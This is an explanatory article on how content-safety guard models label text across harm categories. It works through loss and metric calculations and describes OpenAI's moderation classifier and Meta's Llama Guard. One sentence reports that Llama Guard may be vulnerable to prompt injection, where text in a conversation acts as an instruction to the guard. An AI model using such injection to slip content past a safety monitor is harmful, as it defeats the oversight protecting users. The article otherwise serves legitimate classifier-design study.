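# Multi-label harm categories in content safety classifiers, and the effect of labelling safe text as all zeros

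## Harm categories, label vectors and binary cross-entropy

A guard model is a classifier that checks the prompts people send to a large language model, or the model's responses, against a safety policy. Many guard models give a verdict of safe or unsafe and also name the kinds of harm in the text, such as hate, violence or self-harm. The kinds of harm come from a harm taxonomy, which is a list of categories with a definition of each. In one common design, every category has its own yes-or-no output, and safe text is text for which every output should be "no".

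### Checking prompts and checking responses

An input guard checks the prompt before the language model generates anything. If it flags a prompt, the application can block it, log it, route it elsewhere or escalate it to a person. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on an open guard model of this type, argues for keeping the guard separate from the assistant so that developers can update, calibrate and monitor it on its own. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety evaluation of Arabic language models, describes two kinds of output guard. One classifies the response once it is complete, and the other classifies it token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one) while the model is still writing, so the application can intervene partway through. OpenAI's moderation service covers both the input and the generated output, but it returns scores only after the full text exists, even when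 a developer streams the response to the user.

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) wrote separate instructions for judging prompts and judging responses. In *Llama Guard*, the paper that introduced Meta's guard model of that name, they argue that the tasks differ because users generally ask for information and the model generally supplies it. Meta's documentation for the later Llama Guard 4, *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, specifies that the guard's input must exclude the response when it judges the user's message. When it judges the response, the input must include both, because the user's message supplies context.

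A prompt that threatens to attack the worshippers of a particular religion is harmful. But if a user asks for a short history of that religion and the language model responds with the same threat, the prompt is safe and the response is not, so a guard that checks only prompts will miss it. A guard can also wrongly flag a safe response. OpenAI warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content it is refusing to produce.

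### Three ways to label one message

Binary classification gives each text one label, safe or unsafe. The threatening message is unsafe, and a question such as "How do I butcher a whole chicken?" is safe.

Multi-class classification assigns each text exactly one class from a list, such as safe, hate, violence and self-harm. The threatening message fits two of these classes because it attacks people for their religion, which is hate, and threatens them with physical harm, which is violence. An annotator who picks one of the two records the other as absent. Nothing in the message determines which class to pick, so two careful annotators can read it the same way and still give it different labels.

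Multi-label classification decides each category separately, so a text may have none, one or several. The label vector records these decisions as a list of ones and zeros, with one entry per category. *Classifier Chains* (2019), a review of multi-label methods, uses the same definition and distinguishes multi-class learning by a single restriction, that only one concept can apply to any instance. With the categories in the order hate, violence, self-harm, the threatening message has the label vector (1, 1, 0), and the chicken question has the all-zero vector, (0, 0, 0).

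| Scheme | Threat against a religious group | Cooking question |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | unsafe | safe |
| Multi-class | hate or violence, but not both | safe |
| Multi-label (hate, violence, self-harm) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The word "safe" appears in the first two rows but not in the third, where no entry of the vector represents it. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang et al., 2026) labels its safe training text this way, with a zero for each of twelve harm categories.

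The number of ones in the threatening message's label vector depends on the taxonomy. Inan and colleagues put violence and hate into a single category, so the message gets one. Meta's list of fourteen categories for Llama Guard 4 includes hate crimes as an example under "Violent Crimes" and religious affiliation among the protected characteristics under "Hate", so the message fits two. In OpenAI's list of thirteen, it fits "hate" and the narrower "hate/threatening", which covers hateful content that includes violence or serious harm towards the group. Arguably it also fits "violence", which OpenAI defines as content that depicts death, violence or physical injury. Merging two categories removes the forced choice between that pair only, and the labels no longer distinguish the two.

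### Logits, sigmoid and softmax

A classifier of this kind is a neural network whose last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each category. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and a larger one means stronger evidence for the category. Suppose a half-trained network gives the threatening message logits of 2 for hate, 1 for violence and −3 for self-harm.

The sigmoid function turns one logit z into a probability without looking at the others:

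σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, large positive logits approach 1 and large negative ones approach 0. The three logits above become 0.88, 0.73 and 0.05. Their sum, 1.66, can exceed 1 because each is the probability for a separate yes-or-no question.

The softmax function takes the whole set of logits at once and produces probabilities that sum to one:

softmax(zᵢ) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

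A softmax over the same three logits gives 0.73 for hate, 0.27 for violence and less than 0.01 for self-harm. The logit for violence is unchanged, but its probability has dropped from 0.73 under the sigmoid to 0.27, because softmax probabilities must sum to one and hate has the higher logit. Two categories can therefore never both exceed one half, which is appropriate when exactly one class is correct but not when a message belongs to two.

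The chicken question shows a different problem. Suppose its logits are −4 for hate, −1 for violence and −5 for self-harm, with the violence logit slightly raised by the word "butcher". The sigmoid gives 0.02, 0.27 and 0.01. A softmax over the same three categories gives violence 0.94, because its outputs must sum to 1 and violence is the least unlikely of the three. A softmax classifier therefore needs an explicit "safe" class, whereas a set of sigmoids can represent harmless text with low numbers in every category. A system can also use both functions. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model that uses a softmax to choose between safe and unsafe, and sigmoids for the harm categories.

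### Binary cross-entropy by hand

Training needs a number that measures how wrong the probabilities are. For a single category with label y (0 or 1) and predicted probability p, binary cross-entropy is

ℓ(y, p) = −[ y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p) ]

where log is the natural logarithm. Only one of the two terms is ever active. If the label is 1, the loss is −log p, and if the label is 0, it is −log(1 − p). A prediction of 0.5 costs 0.69 either way. A confident mistake costs far more: a probability of 0.01 for a category that is present gives a loss of 4.6, and there is no upper limit.

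For C categories the losses add up:

L = Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, pᵢ), with i running from 1 to C

*Fast Single-Class Classification and the Principle of Logit Separation* (2017) describes this sum as a set of separate yes-or-no problems that a single network solves together. Each problem is to decide whether the text belongs to one class. The problems share the network's lower layers, but each term of the loss contains only one category's logit and label. Some implementations divide the sum by C, which only changes its scale.

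For the threatening message the calculation runs as follows.

| Category | Logit | Probability | Label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2 | 0.8808 | 1 | −log 0.8808 = 0.127 |
| Violence | 1 | 0.7311 | 1 | −log 0.7311 = 0.313 |
| Self-harm | −3 | 0.0474 | 0 | −log 0.9526 = 0.049 |
| Sum | | | | 0.489 |

And for the chicken question:

| Category | Logit | Probability | Label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
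| Hate | −4 | 0.0180 | 0 | −log 0.9820 = 0.018 |
| Violence | −1 | 0.2689 | 0 | −log 0.7311 = 0.313 |
| Self-harm | −5 | 0.0067 | 0 | −log 0.9933 = 0.007 |
| Sum | | | | 0.338 |

Nearly all of the second total comes from the violence output, because the chicken question is a mild hard negative for violence, a text that resembles the category without belonging to it. Each of the three terms in the sum covers one harm, which the label marks as absent, and no term covers whether the text as a whole is safe. Training then uses the sum's gradients to adjust the network's weights in the direction that lowers the sum.

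Suppose instead that the annotator of the threatening message had to pick one category and chose hate, so the training set stored the label as (1, 0, 0). The violence term becomes −log(1 − 0.7311), or 1.313, and the total loss roughly triples, from 0.489 to 1.489. The whole increase comes from the violence term, which now penalizes the classifier for correctly detecting a threat.

### Thresholds, precision, recall and F1

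A category counts as present if its probability is above a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier correctly labels the threatening message (1, 1, 0) and the chicken question (0, 0, 0). At 0.25, it wrongly labels the chicken question as violence.

The same category scores can also give an overall verdict. When Inan and colleagues compared Llama Guard with moderation services that return one score per category, they used the highest category score as the score for "unsafe". By that rule, the threatening message scores 0.88 and the chicken question 0.27, and a text is classed as unsafe if any category scores above the threshold. OpenAI tells developers that policies built on its category scores, such as thresholds, may need recalibration as it upgrades the underlying model.

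To see how well a threshold works, imagine 1,000 messages of which 40 are harmful. The proportion is realistic: Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, found that 96.57% of randomly sampled messages from OpenAI's production traffic were safe. At a threshold of 0.5 the guard flags 50 messages, and 30 of those are harmful. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 30 out of 50, or 0.60. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the guard flags, 30 out of 40, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

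F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2 · 0.60 · 0.75 / 1.35 = 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a guard needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, would be 97% here, compared with 96% for a guard that never flags anything.

Moving the threshold trades precision against recall.

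| Threshold | Messages flagged | Harmful among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 120 | 38 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.48 |

A children's education service might accept the bottom row and a newsroom might want the top one, so a score at a single threshold is a poor measure of the classifier's usefulness to either. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, covers all thresholds. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold falls, and the area is roughly the sum of each gain in recall multiplied by the precision there. For the three thresholds above, plus a last step at which the guard flags everything and precision falls to 0.04, the sum is 0.45 · 0.90 + 0.30 · 0.60 + 0.20 · 0.32 + 0.05 · 0.04, or about 0.65. A full calculation uses every distinct score as a threshold. A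 perfect classifier has an AUPRC of 1, while one that scores messages at random has an AUPRC near the share of harmful messages, here 0.04.

A popular alternative, the ROC curve, plots recall against the false positive rate, the share of safe texts that the classifier wrongly flags. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, show that the ROC curve can mislead when negatives far outnumber positives. Among the 1,000 messages, the guard wrongly flags 20 of 960 safe ones at a threshold of 0.5. Its false positive rate is only 2%, but 40% of its flags are wrong.

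Published figures need the same care, because precision, F1 and AUPRC all change with the share of harmful text, which is usually much larger in benchmarks than in ordinary traffic. The smaller of the two *HaloGuard 1.0* models has an average F1 of 90.9 (out of 100) over seven benchmarks, with a false positive rate of 4.3% and a miss rate of 9.5%. If those rates carried over to the 1,000 messages, the model would catch about 36 of the 40 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 41 safe ones, so more than half of its flags would be false alarms, even though the classifier would be no worse than before.

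Each separate category gets its own score. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives an AUPRC of 0.875 for violence, 0.790 for hate and 0.711 for hate/threatening on a test set of public text. Some of the difference may be due to how rare each category is in the test set rather than how hard it is to recognise. All three scores are relevant to the threatening message, but none is the probability that the service will flag it as unsafe.

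That gap between category scores and the verdict raises two questions about this design. The first is what categories add to a guard model whose main job is to separate safe text from unsafe. The second is how teaching a classifier "safe" only as the absence of every listed category affects training and the final verdict.

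## OpenAI's 2022 moderation classifier and the reasons for separate categories

OpenAI launched its free Moderation API in 2022. Markov and colleagues described the classifier behind it in a paper that first circulated that year. The paper is an early, detailed account of a multi-label safety classifier in commercial use. It covers the category definitions, the annotators' work, the network, the frequency of each harm in real traffic, and several mistakes that the team found and only partly fixed.

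### The moderation service today

The 2022 classifier had eight outputs, and the current model, omni-moderation, has thirteen. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), omni-moderation is based on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, and accepts images as well as text. The five extra outputs are harassment/threatening, self-harm/intent, self-harm/instructions, illicit and illicit/violent. The two "illicit" categories, which cover advice on how to commit wrongdoing, were added in the 2024 model. Until then, a phrase like "how to shoplift" fitted none of the service's categories, so its correct label was all zeros, the same as for a question about cooking.

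For each input, the service returns an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, shows the result for a frame from a war film. The service flags violence, which scores 0.86, but not violence/graphic, which scores 0.38. The thirteen scores sum to 1.24, so they cannot come from a single softmax. Harassment/threatening also scores slightly higher than harassment (0.0022 against 0.0012), although every threatening case is by definition a case of harassment. Both scores are too low to matter here, but separate outputs clearly need not respect the nesting of the categories.

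The guide gives no formula for the overall flag. OpenAI advises developers to start with the flag, then use the categories for logging, routing and human-review queues. It also advises them not to treat the scores as an automatic decision to block.

OpenAI's open safety models, the two sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard, have no fixed list of categories. A developer writes a policy in ordinary language, and the model takes the policy and the text as input, reasons about them and outputs a label. gpt-oss-safeguard is an open version of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, the internal tool lets the company update its policies in production quickly. For teenage users, developers can start from the ready-made policies in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

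OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that both models reached an F1 of 82.9% on the public test set that Markov and colleagues released, which Meta also used for Llama Guard. An internal test gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as right only if it matched the correct label for every policy. The larger model scored 46.3%. This is less bad than it looks, because a model that was right 91% of the time on each of eight policies, with independent errors, would get all eight right only 47% of the time.

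Fixed categories are still useful alongside these models. OpenAI has observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Reasoning about every message is also slow and expensive, so the company uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content Safety Reasoner should assess.

### Five categories and their safe levels

The 2022 taxonomy has five top-level categories. Three of them have graded levels, only some of which count as "undesired".

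| Category | Undesired | Not undesired | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual (S) | S1: erotic, depicting nothing illegal; S2: acts that could be illegal in real life; S3: involving minors | S0: non-erotic or contextual, such as medical text or sex education | S, S3 |
| Hate (H) | H1: derogatory stereotypes, or support for hateful statements; H2: threats or calls for violence | H0.a: neutral mention of a group's identity; H0.b: hate speech in context, such as a quotation with commentary | H, H2 |
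| Violence (V) | V1: threats or support for violence; V2: extremely graphic violence | V0: neutral depictions in context | V, V2 |
| Self-harm (SH) | graphic description of self-harm, or support for it | no separate level | SH |
| Harassment (HR) | content that may torment or annoy real individuals, or make harassment more likely | no separate level | HR |

The network has one output for each top-level category and one for each of the three most severe levels, S3, H2 and V2. Only annotators use the other levels. The threat against a religious group from the earlier examples fits H2 and V1, so its label vector has ones for hate, violence and H2, and zeros for the other five outputs.

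A sex-education leaflet (S0), an article that quotes a racist speech to criticise it (H0.b) and a question about butchering a chicken all get eight zeros, even though the annotators' instructions distinguish between them. The safe levels are still useful because annotators can assign them to texts that discuss a harm without being harmful themselves.

Markov and colleagues chose where to draw each category's boundary. They acknowledge that S2 follows US law most closely, and that "I will kill you" counts as violence under their rules even though it might be unobjectionable in a novel.

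### Why not a single harmfulness score

Harms of the same kind can differ greatly in severity. Markov and colleagues compare a call to kill all members of a group with a claim that the group is dishonest. Both are hateful, but their consequences may be very different. A single score doesn't reliably reflect that difference because it measures the classifier's confidence rather than the severity of the harm, so a crude insult may score 0.99 and a veiled threat 0.6. A separate H2 output estimates whether the text contains a threat.

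Customers also differ in which categories they need to restrict. Suppose a news site and a sex-education service use the same classifier, and it scores a war report 0.7 for violence and a leaflet on contraception 0.7 for sexual content. With separate scores, the news site can raise its violence threshold to 0.9 and keep a strict limit on sexual content, and the education service can do the reverse. If the classifier gave only one harmfulness score, both texts would get 0.7, and neither customer could accept one without the other. Markov and colleagues mention educational applications among the uses that need control over individual categories.

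"A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World" argues that subcategories can greatly reduce disagreement between annotators. This is plausible, because annotators can match a sentence to a description, such as a neutral mention, a derogatory stereotype or a call for violence, instead of deciding for themselves what counts as "harmful". But the paper doesn't compare disagreement with and without subcategories, so the claim is based on practitioners' experience rather than a measured effect.

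Separate outputs also make errors easier to find. On the public test set, the 2022 classifier's AUPRC ranged from 0.97 for sexual content to 0.61 for graphic violence, and a single figure for "harmful" would not show that range. The team also scored annotators' work by category, so it could see which definition they were misapplying and retrain them on it.

Then there is the question of what to do after a flag. OpenAI treats different harms in ChatGPT very differently:

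- If someone appears to be planning violence, it may ban the account, and it notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).
- If a user seems to be at risk of self-harm, ChatGPT offers local crisis resources. An adult can also nominate a friend or relative in advance, and under the procedure in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), that person may get a short notice once human reviewers have looked at the case. In 2025 the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, for reasons of privacy that it gave in OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*.
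- Child sexual abuse material leads to an immediate ban and a report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearing house, as OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) sets out. The company released a separate tool for detecting such material in November 2026, with OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

If a classifier labelled text only as safe or unsafe, messages from a suicidal user and a would-be attacker would go into the same queue, and the wrong response to either could do harm.

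This is a strong argument for knowing the category, but a weaker one for the eight-output design. OpenAI lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching (comparison with digital fingerprints of known files) among its detection tools, and trained staff then review the flagged conversations. A system could instead classify each text as safe or unsafe first, then identify the harm only in the unsafe texts. That would be enough for routing and most auditing, but a customer with stricter standards would still need category scores for texts already classified as safe.

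### What categories cost

With separate categories, each text needs eight decisions instead of one, and someone has to write and maintain a definition for each category. Markov and colleagues held regular sessions to review ambiguous cases and disagreements between annotators and internal auditors, then revised the instructions.

The boundaries between categories are blurry, so to limit ambiguity the team tried to make categories and subcategories "as mutually exclusive as possible". This is an odd aim for a classifier that can apply several categories at once, but annotators presumably find definitions easier to apply when they don't overlap, even though a real message can fit more than one. Some distinctions are very fine. For example, under OpenAI's current definitions, abusing people for their religion is hate, but abusing chess players is harassment.

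An experiment in *ProGuard* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much disagreement remains. Three AI models assigned unsafe texts and images to 28 subcategories. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect), was about 0.7. For roughly 7% of items, no two models agreed, and the team discarded those. The annotators were models rather than people, and they labelled only content already known to be unsafe, so the kappa doesn't measure how reliably either people or models separate safe content from unsafe.

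Narrower categories are also rarer, and classifiers do worse on them. In OpenAI's published results for the current model, every subcategory has a lower AUPRC than its parent. For example, AUPRC falls from 0.832 for harassment to 0.637 for harassment/threatening, and from 0.841 for self-harm to 0.673 for self-harm/instructions. Rarity in the test set may explain part of the gap, but misses are likely to matter most in the severe subcategories.

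Finally, a fixed list of categories ties the classifier to one policy. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, point out that one platform may forbid what another permits or even promotes, and that a classifier with fixed categories needs a lot of labelled data and costly retraining whenever the policy changes. *CoPE* presents their own model, which reads written policies, so they have an interest in the argument, but the 2022 results support it. Markov and colleagues compared their classifier with Perspective API, a service for moderating online comments from Google's Jigsaw unit. On OpenAI's own test set, OpenAI's classifier did better on all four categories that could be compared. On Jigsaw's data, Perspective did better on four of five labels, even though OpenAI had trained on half of Jigsaw's training set. Several of these comparisons are approximate because the two services'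 categories don't match exactly.

Yu and colleagues argue that guard models with predefined taxonomies struggle with new risks that those taxonomies don't cover. They also note that many existing models focus on the binary verdict and neglect categories, which suggests that many developers consider the verdict sufficient.

### Eight heads on one transformer

The classifier of Markov and colleagues starts from a small GPT model, a transformer pretrained on a large body of text. The team replaced its final layer with eight heads, one for each output. The transformer turns a text into a vector, which is sent to every head. Each head passes the vector through a layer of 256 units and combines their values into a single score. If the vector had 768 numbers, each head would contain about 197,000 weights and all eight about 1.6 million, a small addition to a language model.

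Markov and colleagues found that separate heads avoided interference between categories better than one larger block ending in eight scores, and needed fewer parameters. They published no figures for the comparison, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

In a shared block, the same hidden units feed all eight scores. Sexual content is about fifty times as common in OpenAI's traffic as threatening hate, so training can adjust those units to improve the sexual score many times before an example of threatening hate counteracts the change. With separate heads, an error on sexual content changes only the sexual head and the shared transformer, where the categories can still interfere with each other.

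The paper refers only to a "regular classification loss" for this stage. Eight independent heads with one score each would suit binary cross-entropy.

### Finding the rare harms

The frequencies in production traffic explain much of the rest of the design. Markov and colleagues had annotators label two sets of texts, one picked at random and one picked by active learning, in which the current model helps choose what people label next.

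| Label | Random sampling | Active learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
| Sexual, involving minors (S3) | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 |
| Hate, threatening (H2) | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
| Violence, graphic (V2) | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 |
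| Safe | 96.57% | 59.54% | |

Ten thousand random texts would contain about 17 examples of hate, 9 of self-harm and 3 of threatening hate. Their label vectors would have 80,000 entries in total, and about 330 of those would be ones. If a developer trained on this sample, more than 99% of the terms in the loss would push a score down.

The percentages are approximate. The eight harm rates in the random column add up to 3.30%, but 3.43% of the texts were unsafe. The sum should be at least 3.43% if every unsafe text has at least one label, and rounding is too small to explain the difference. Elsewhere in the paper, the rates for self-harm and threatening hate in user prompts are 0.04% and 0.017%, about half of those in the table. The active-learning column is more consistent. Its five top-level categories add up to 46.8%, although only 40.5% of the texts were unsafe, so some texts must belong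 to two or more categories.

Active learning worked in three stages. First the team drew a large random sample of production text, masked personal information and scored everything with the latest model. Then three selection methods ran side by side:

- random choice, which kept part of the data close to real traffic;
- random choice among texts that scored above a threshold for some category, which were likely to be harmful;
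- uncertainty sampling, which picked texts with a category score closest to 0.5, where the model was least sure.

In the last stage, the team pooled the selections and reweighted each metadata group in proportion to the square root of its size. A source with 10,000 texts would count ten times as much as a source with 100, rather than a hundred times as much. The team labelled the resulting sample, retrained the model and repeated the process.

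To measure the benefit of active learning, Markov and colleagues ran the loop twice from the same 6,000 labelled public examples, once with active learning and once with purely random selection. In each of three rounds, the current model scored 500,000 production texts and the team chose about 2,000 of them for labelling. At the rates in the table, 2,000 random texts would contain about two examples of self-harm and probably none of threatening hate, while 2,000 chosen by active learning would contain about 37 and 13. After three rounds, active learning had raised AUPRC more than random selection in every category, with an improvement of up to tenfold for rare ones. A gain that large is possible only when the starting score is very low, as it was here. In a separate experiment, a model trained only on public data had an AUPRC of 0.063 for self-harm on production text.

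The safe texts that active learning selects are also useful. About 60% of the selected texts turned out to be safe, and many of those must have been selected because the model gave them a high or uncertain score. Labelling one of these hard negatives as all zeros corrects a mistake, while giving a random recipe the same label mostly confirms what the model already predicts.

If the model confidently gives a harmful text a score near zero, active learning can find it only through the random part of the selection, where about one text in 3,300 is threatening hate. Active learning also raises the unsafe share of the training data from 3% to 40%, so without recalibration, a model trained on that data may give ordinary traffic scores that are too high. The 2024 upgrade introduced calibrated scores, which OpenAI describes as closer to the real probability of a violation. OpenAI still uses active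 learning to help build the training data for its current model.

### Checking labels that are nearly all zero

Annotators make mistakes, so an auditor usually labels some of the same texts to measure how often the two agree. When positive labels are this rare, the agreement rate is as uninformative as accuracy is for a guard model. An annotator who never marked anything as self-harm would agree with a perfect auditor on 99.91% of random texts while missing every real case.

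Markov and colleagues therefore stopped choosing texts for audit at random. For each category, they took 10 texts that annotators had labelled as undesired and 10 to which the model gave a probability above 50%. An auditor labelled all 20, and the team computed the annotators' F1 score, treating the auditor's labels as correct. The auditor could find the annotators' false alarms in the first group and their misses in the second.

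Suppose the auditor confirms 8 of the 10 texts that annotators marked as self-harm. Of another 10 texts that the model scored highly, the auditor considers 9 to be self-harm, and annotators had marked 6 of those 9 but not the tenth text. In total, the annotators made 14 correct marks, 2 false alarms and 3 misses. Precision is 14/16, recall is 14/17 and F1 is 0.85. F1 would drop noticeably if the annotators got worse, but on random traffic their agreement with the auditor could still be above 99.9%.

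Twenty texts are a small sample, and the estimate of recall depends on the model, because a harmful text that both the annotators and the model missed will never reach the auditor.

In a second check, the team periodically split the whole training set in half, trained a model on each half and used each model to score the other half. They flagged texts whose predictions contradicted the stored labels and audited a random portion of them. If more than 30% of that portion was mislabelled, annotators relabelled every flagged text. This can catch a harmful text labelled with eight zeros, provided that the model was trained on enough similar texts with correct labels.

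### "Black women" and black blankets

A classifier can make errors even when its training labels are correct, if a harmless phrase appears mostly in harmful examples. Earlier versions of the classifier gave a high hate score to the phrase "black women." Markov and colleagues traced a probable cause for a similar error with the phrase "all immigrants." The phrase appeared in 21 training examples, of which 17 were hateful and 4 were safe. A classifier that always treated the phrase as hateful would have been right on 81% of them.

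Adding more ordinary safe text would do little to fix this. A recipe is labelled zero in every category, but it contains neither the name of a group nor an insult, so training on it doesn't teach the network to separate the two.

To fix this, the team wrote templates that tended to trigger the hate output, such as "[subject] is selfish", and filled in the subject with either a real demographic group or an arbitrary object, such as "black blanket". The team labelled the sentences about groups as hate and the sentences about objects as safe. Because both kinds of sentence contain the same insult, and may both contain the word "black", the classifier can lower its loss on both only by using the combination of insult and subject. Markov and colleagues give essentially this explanation for why the data helped.

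Adding 69,000 of these synthetic examples to about 90,000 public ones raised the AUPRC for hate on production text from 0.417 to 0.551. The AUPRC also rose for most other categories, including from 0.393 to 0.570 for threatening hate, but fell from 0.165 to 0.093 for graphic violence.

The experiment had no control group with 69,000 extra examples that lacked the contrast, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the pairing and how much from the extra data. In another test, performance got worse when the team added a much larger amount of synthetic text, labelled according to the prompts that generated it rather than by people, which suggests that quantity alone did not explain the gain. But that test started from a larger and better training set, so the two results are not directly comparable. Adding a further 60,000 labelled texts from production traffic helped more than either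 change and brought the AUPRC for hate to 0.843.

The bias shrank but did not disappear. Markov and colleagues warned that the word "gay" could still raise the hate score and that "her" could raise the sexual score. In June 2026 OpenAI gave a similar warning about demographic bias in its current model. The only figures it gave for the remedy were the 0.417 and 0.551 from the earlier model.

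## Llama Guard, which writes "safe" or a list of categories

OpenAI's 2022 classifier replaced the last layer of a language model with eight heads and represented safe text as eight zeros. Meta's first Llama Guard, released in December 2023, keeps the whole language model and writes its classification as text. Inan and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a general model with seven billion parameters, to write "safe" for a harmless text and "unsafe" plus a list of categories for a harmful one.

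Inan and colleagues objected to fixed policies, as Chakrabarti and colleagues later did. They added that customers couldn't fine-tune the existing moderation services on their own data, because the services were available only through an API. Llama Guard takes its policy as part of the input, so a developer can change the policy by editing a few lines of text.

### The policy is in the prompt and the verdict is the first word

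Every input to Llama Guard has four parts:

- the task, which is to check either the user's messages or the assistant's;
- the policy, a numbered list of categories with a description of what each one forbids and allows;
- the conversation, which may have one turn or several;
- the output format, which requires "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if the verdict is "unsafe", the codes of the violated categories on the second.

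In an example from the paper, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The correct output is "safe" when the task is to judge the user, but "unsafe" followed by "O3", the code for Criminal Planning in that prompt, when the task is to judge the assistant. The same model does both jobs, and only the wording of the task changes.

The descriptions can contain rules that a category's name doesn't suggest. Under the 2023 self-harm policy, when a person expresses an intention to harm themselves, any response that doesn't link to appropriate health resources is a violation, even if it is supportive.

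A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step a softmax gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. "Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens for Llama 2, so the model gives its verdict in the first token. The probability of "unsafe" at that step is the classifier's score. If the threat against a religious group gets 0.90 for "unsafe", 0.09 for "safe" and 0.01 for all other tokens together, its score is 0.90. A developer can compare this score with a threshold, as with a sigmoid output.

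In Llama Guard, "safe" and "unsafe" compete for probability instead of each having its own sigmoid, and "safe" is the explicit harmless class that a softmax classifier needs. In ordinary language-model training, the loss is the sum of −log p over the tokens of the correct output, where p is the probability the model gave each one. If a half-trained model gives the right first word a probability of 0.8 for both the threat and the question about butchering a chicken, that word adds 0.223 to the loss for each text. The chicken question adds nothing more, apart from the loss on the marker that ends the output. The threat also needs a category code, which adds 0.511 if the model gives it a probability of 0.6.

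Llama Guard learns directly from the chicken question only that the first word should be "safe". With sigmoid outputs, a classifier would get a separate "no" for violence, hate and self-harm from the same question. Llama Guard learns to write category codes only from unsafe examples, so it learns which code to write once it has already written "unsafe".

A category code either appears in the generated list or doesn't, so a news site can't use the list to set a lenient threshold for violence and a strict one for sexual content. Each code also depends on the codes before it, because a language model conditions every token on the earlier ones. Llama Guard also reads instructions, and Inan and colleagues warn that it may be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text inside the conversation acts as an instruction to the guard.

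### 13,997 examples with one category each

The training data began with prompts from a dataset Anthropic had published, in which people compared a model's responses for harmlessness. Inan and colleagues kept only the first human message of each conversation. One of Meta's internal Llama models then wrote new responses, some cooperating with the request and some refusing. Meta's red team, the staff who normally probe its models for failures, labelled the results.

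| Category | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 7,228 | 6,550 |
| Criminal Planning | 3,915 | 4,292 |
| Violence & Hate | 1,750 | 1,909 |
| Regulated or Controlled Substances | 566 | 581 |
| Sexual Content | 283 | 347 |
| Guns & Illegal Weapons | 166 | 222 |
| Suicide & Self-Harm | 89 | 96 |
| Total | 13,997 | 13,997 |

About 52% of the prompts and 47% of the responses are safe, so the two possible first words are almost equally common. By comparison, 97% of texts in OpenAI's production traffic were safe. The harm categories are much less balanced. Criminal Planning makes up 58% of the unsafe prompts, while self-harm has only 89 examples. The team set aside a random quarter of the data for evaluation, which left about 67 self-harm examples for training.

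Both columns add up to 13,997, the number of prompt-response pairs, so each prompt and each response is counted once. If annotators had recorded two harms for some texts, the counts would add up to more than the number of texts, as they did in OpenAI's active-learning sample. The annotation form is consistent with this, since the red team filled in a safe-or-unsafe label and a category for each prompt and each response.

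The definition of Criminal Planning also suggests that annotators had to pick one category. It covers crimes such as arson, kidnapping and theft, but only when the text could not count as a violation of any other category. Annotators would hardly need this rule if they could choose several categories.

The abstract of the Llama Guard paper describes the task as multi-class classification, and a later passage states that the output format accommodates multi-label classification. The first description fits the published data, and the second fits the format. A request for help with running a drug laboratory and buying an illegal gun to guard it violates two categories, but if the annotator recorded only the drugs, the target output ends after one code. Training then penalises the model for adding the second code, just as a (1, 0, 0) label penalises a sigmoid classifier for detecting the violence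 in a hateful threat.

### Removing categories from the policy

A developer who deletes a category from the policy expects Llama Guard to stop enforcing it. Training on the same six categories every time wouldn't teach the model to do this, because it could memorise the list and ignore the prompt. Inan and colleagues therefore altered the policy in some training examples. They either deleted a random number of categories that the text did not violate and kept the label, or deleted every category that it did violate and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers between examples, so that the model had to use the list to find the right code.

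For the threat against a religious group, which falls under Violence & Hate, the method gives these training targets:

| Categories in the prompt | Correct output |
|---|---|
| All six | "unsafe", then the code for Violence & Hate |
| Violence & Hate, Sexual Content, Criminal Planning | "unsafe", then the code for Violence & Hate |
| All except Violence & Hate | "safe" |

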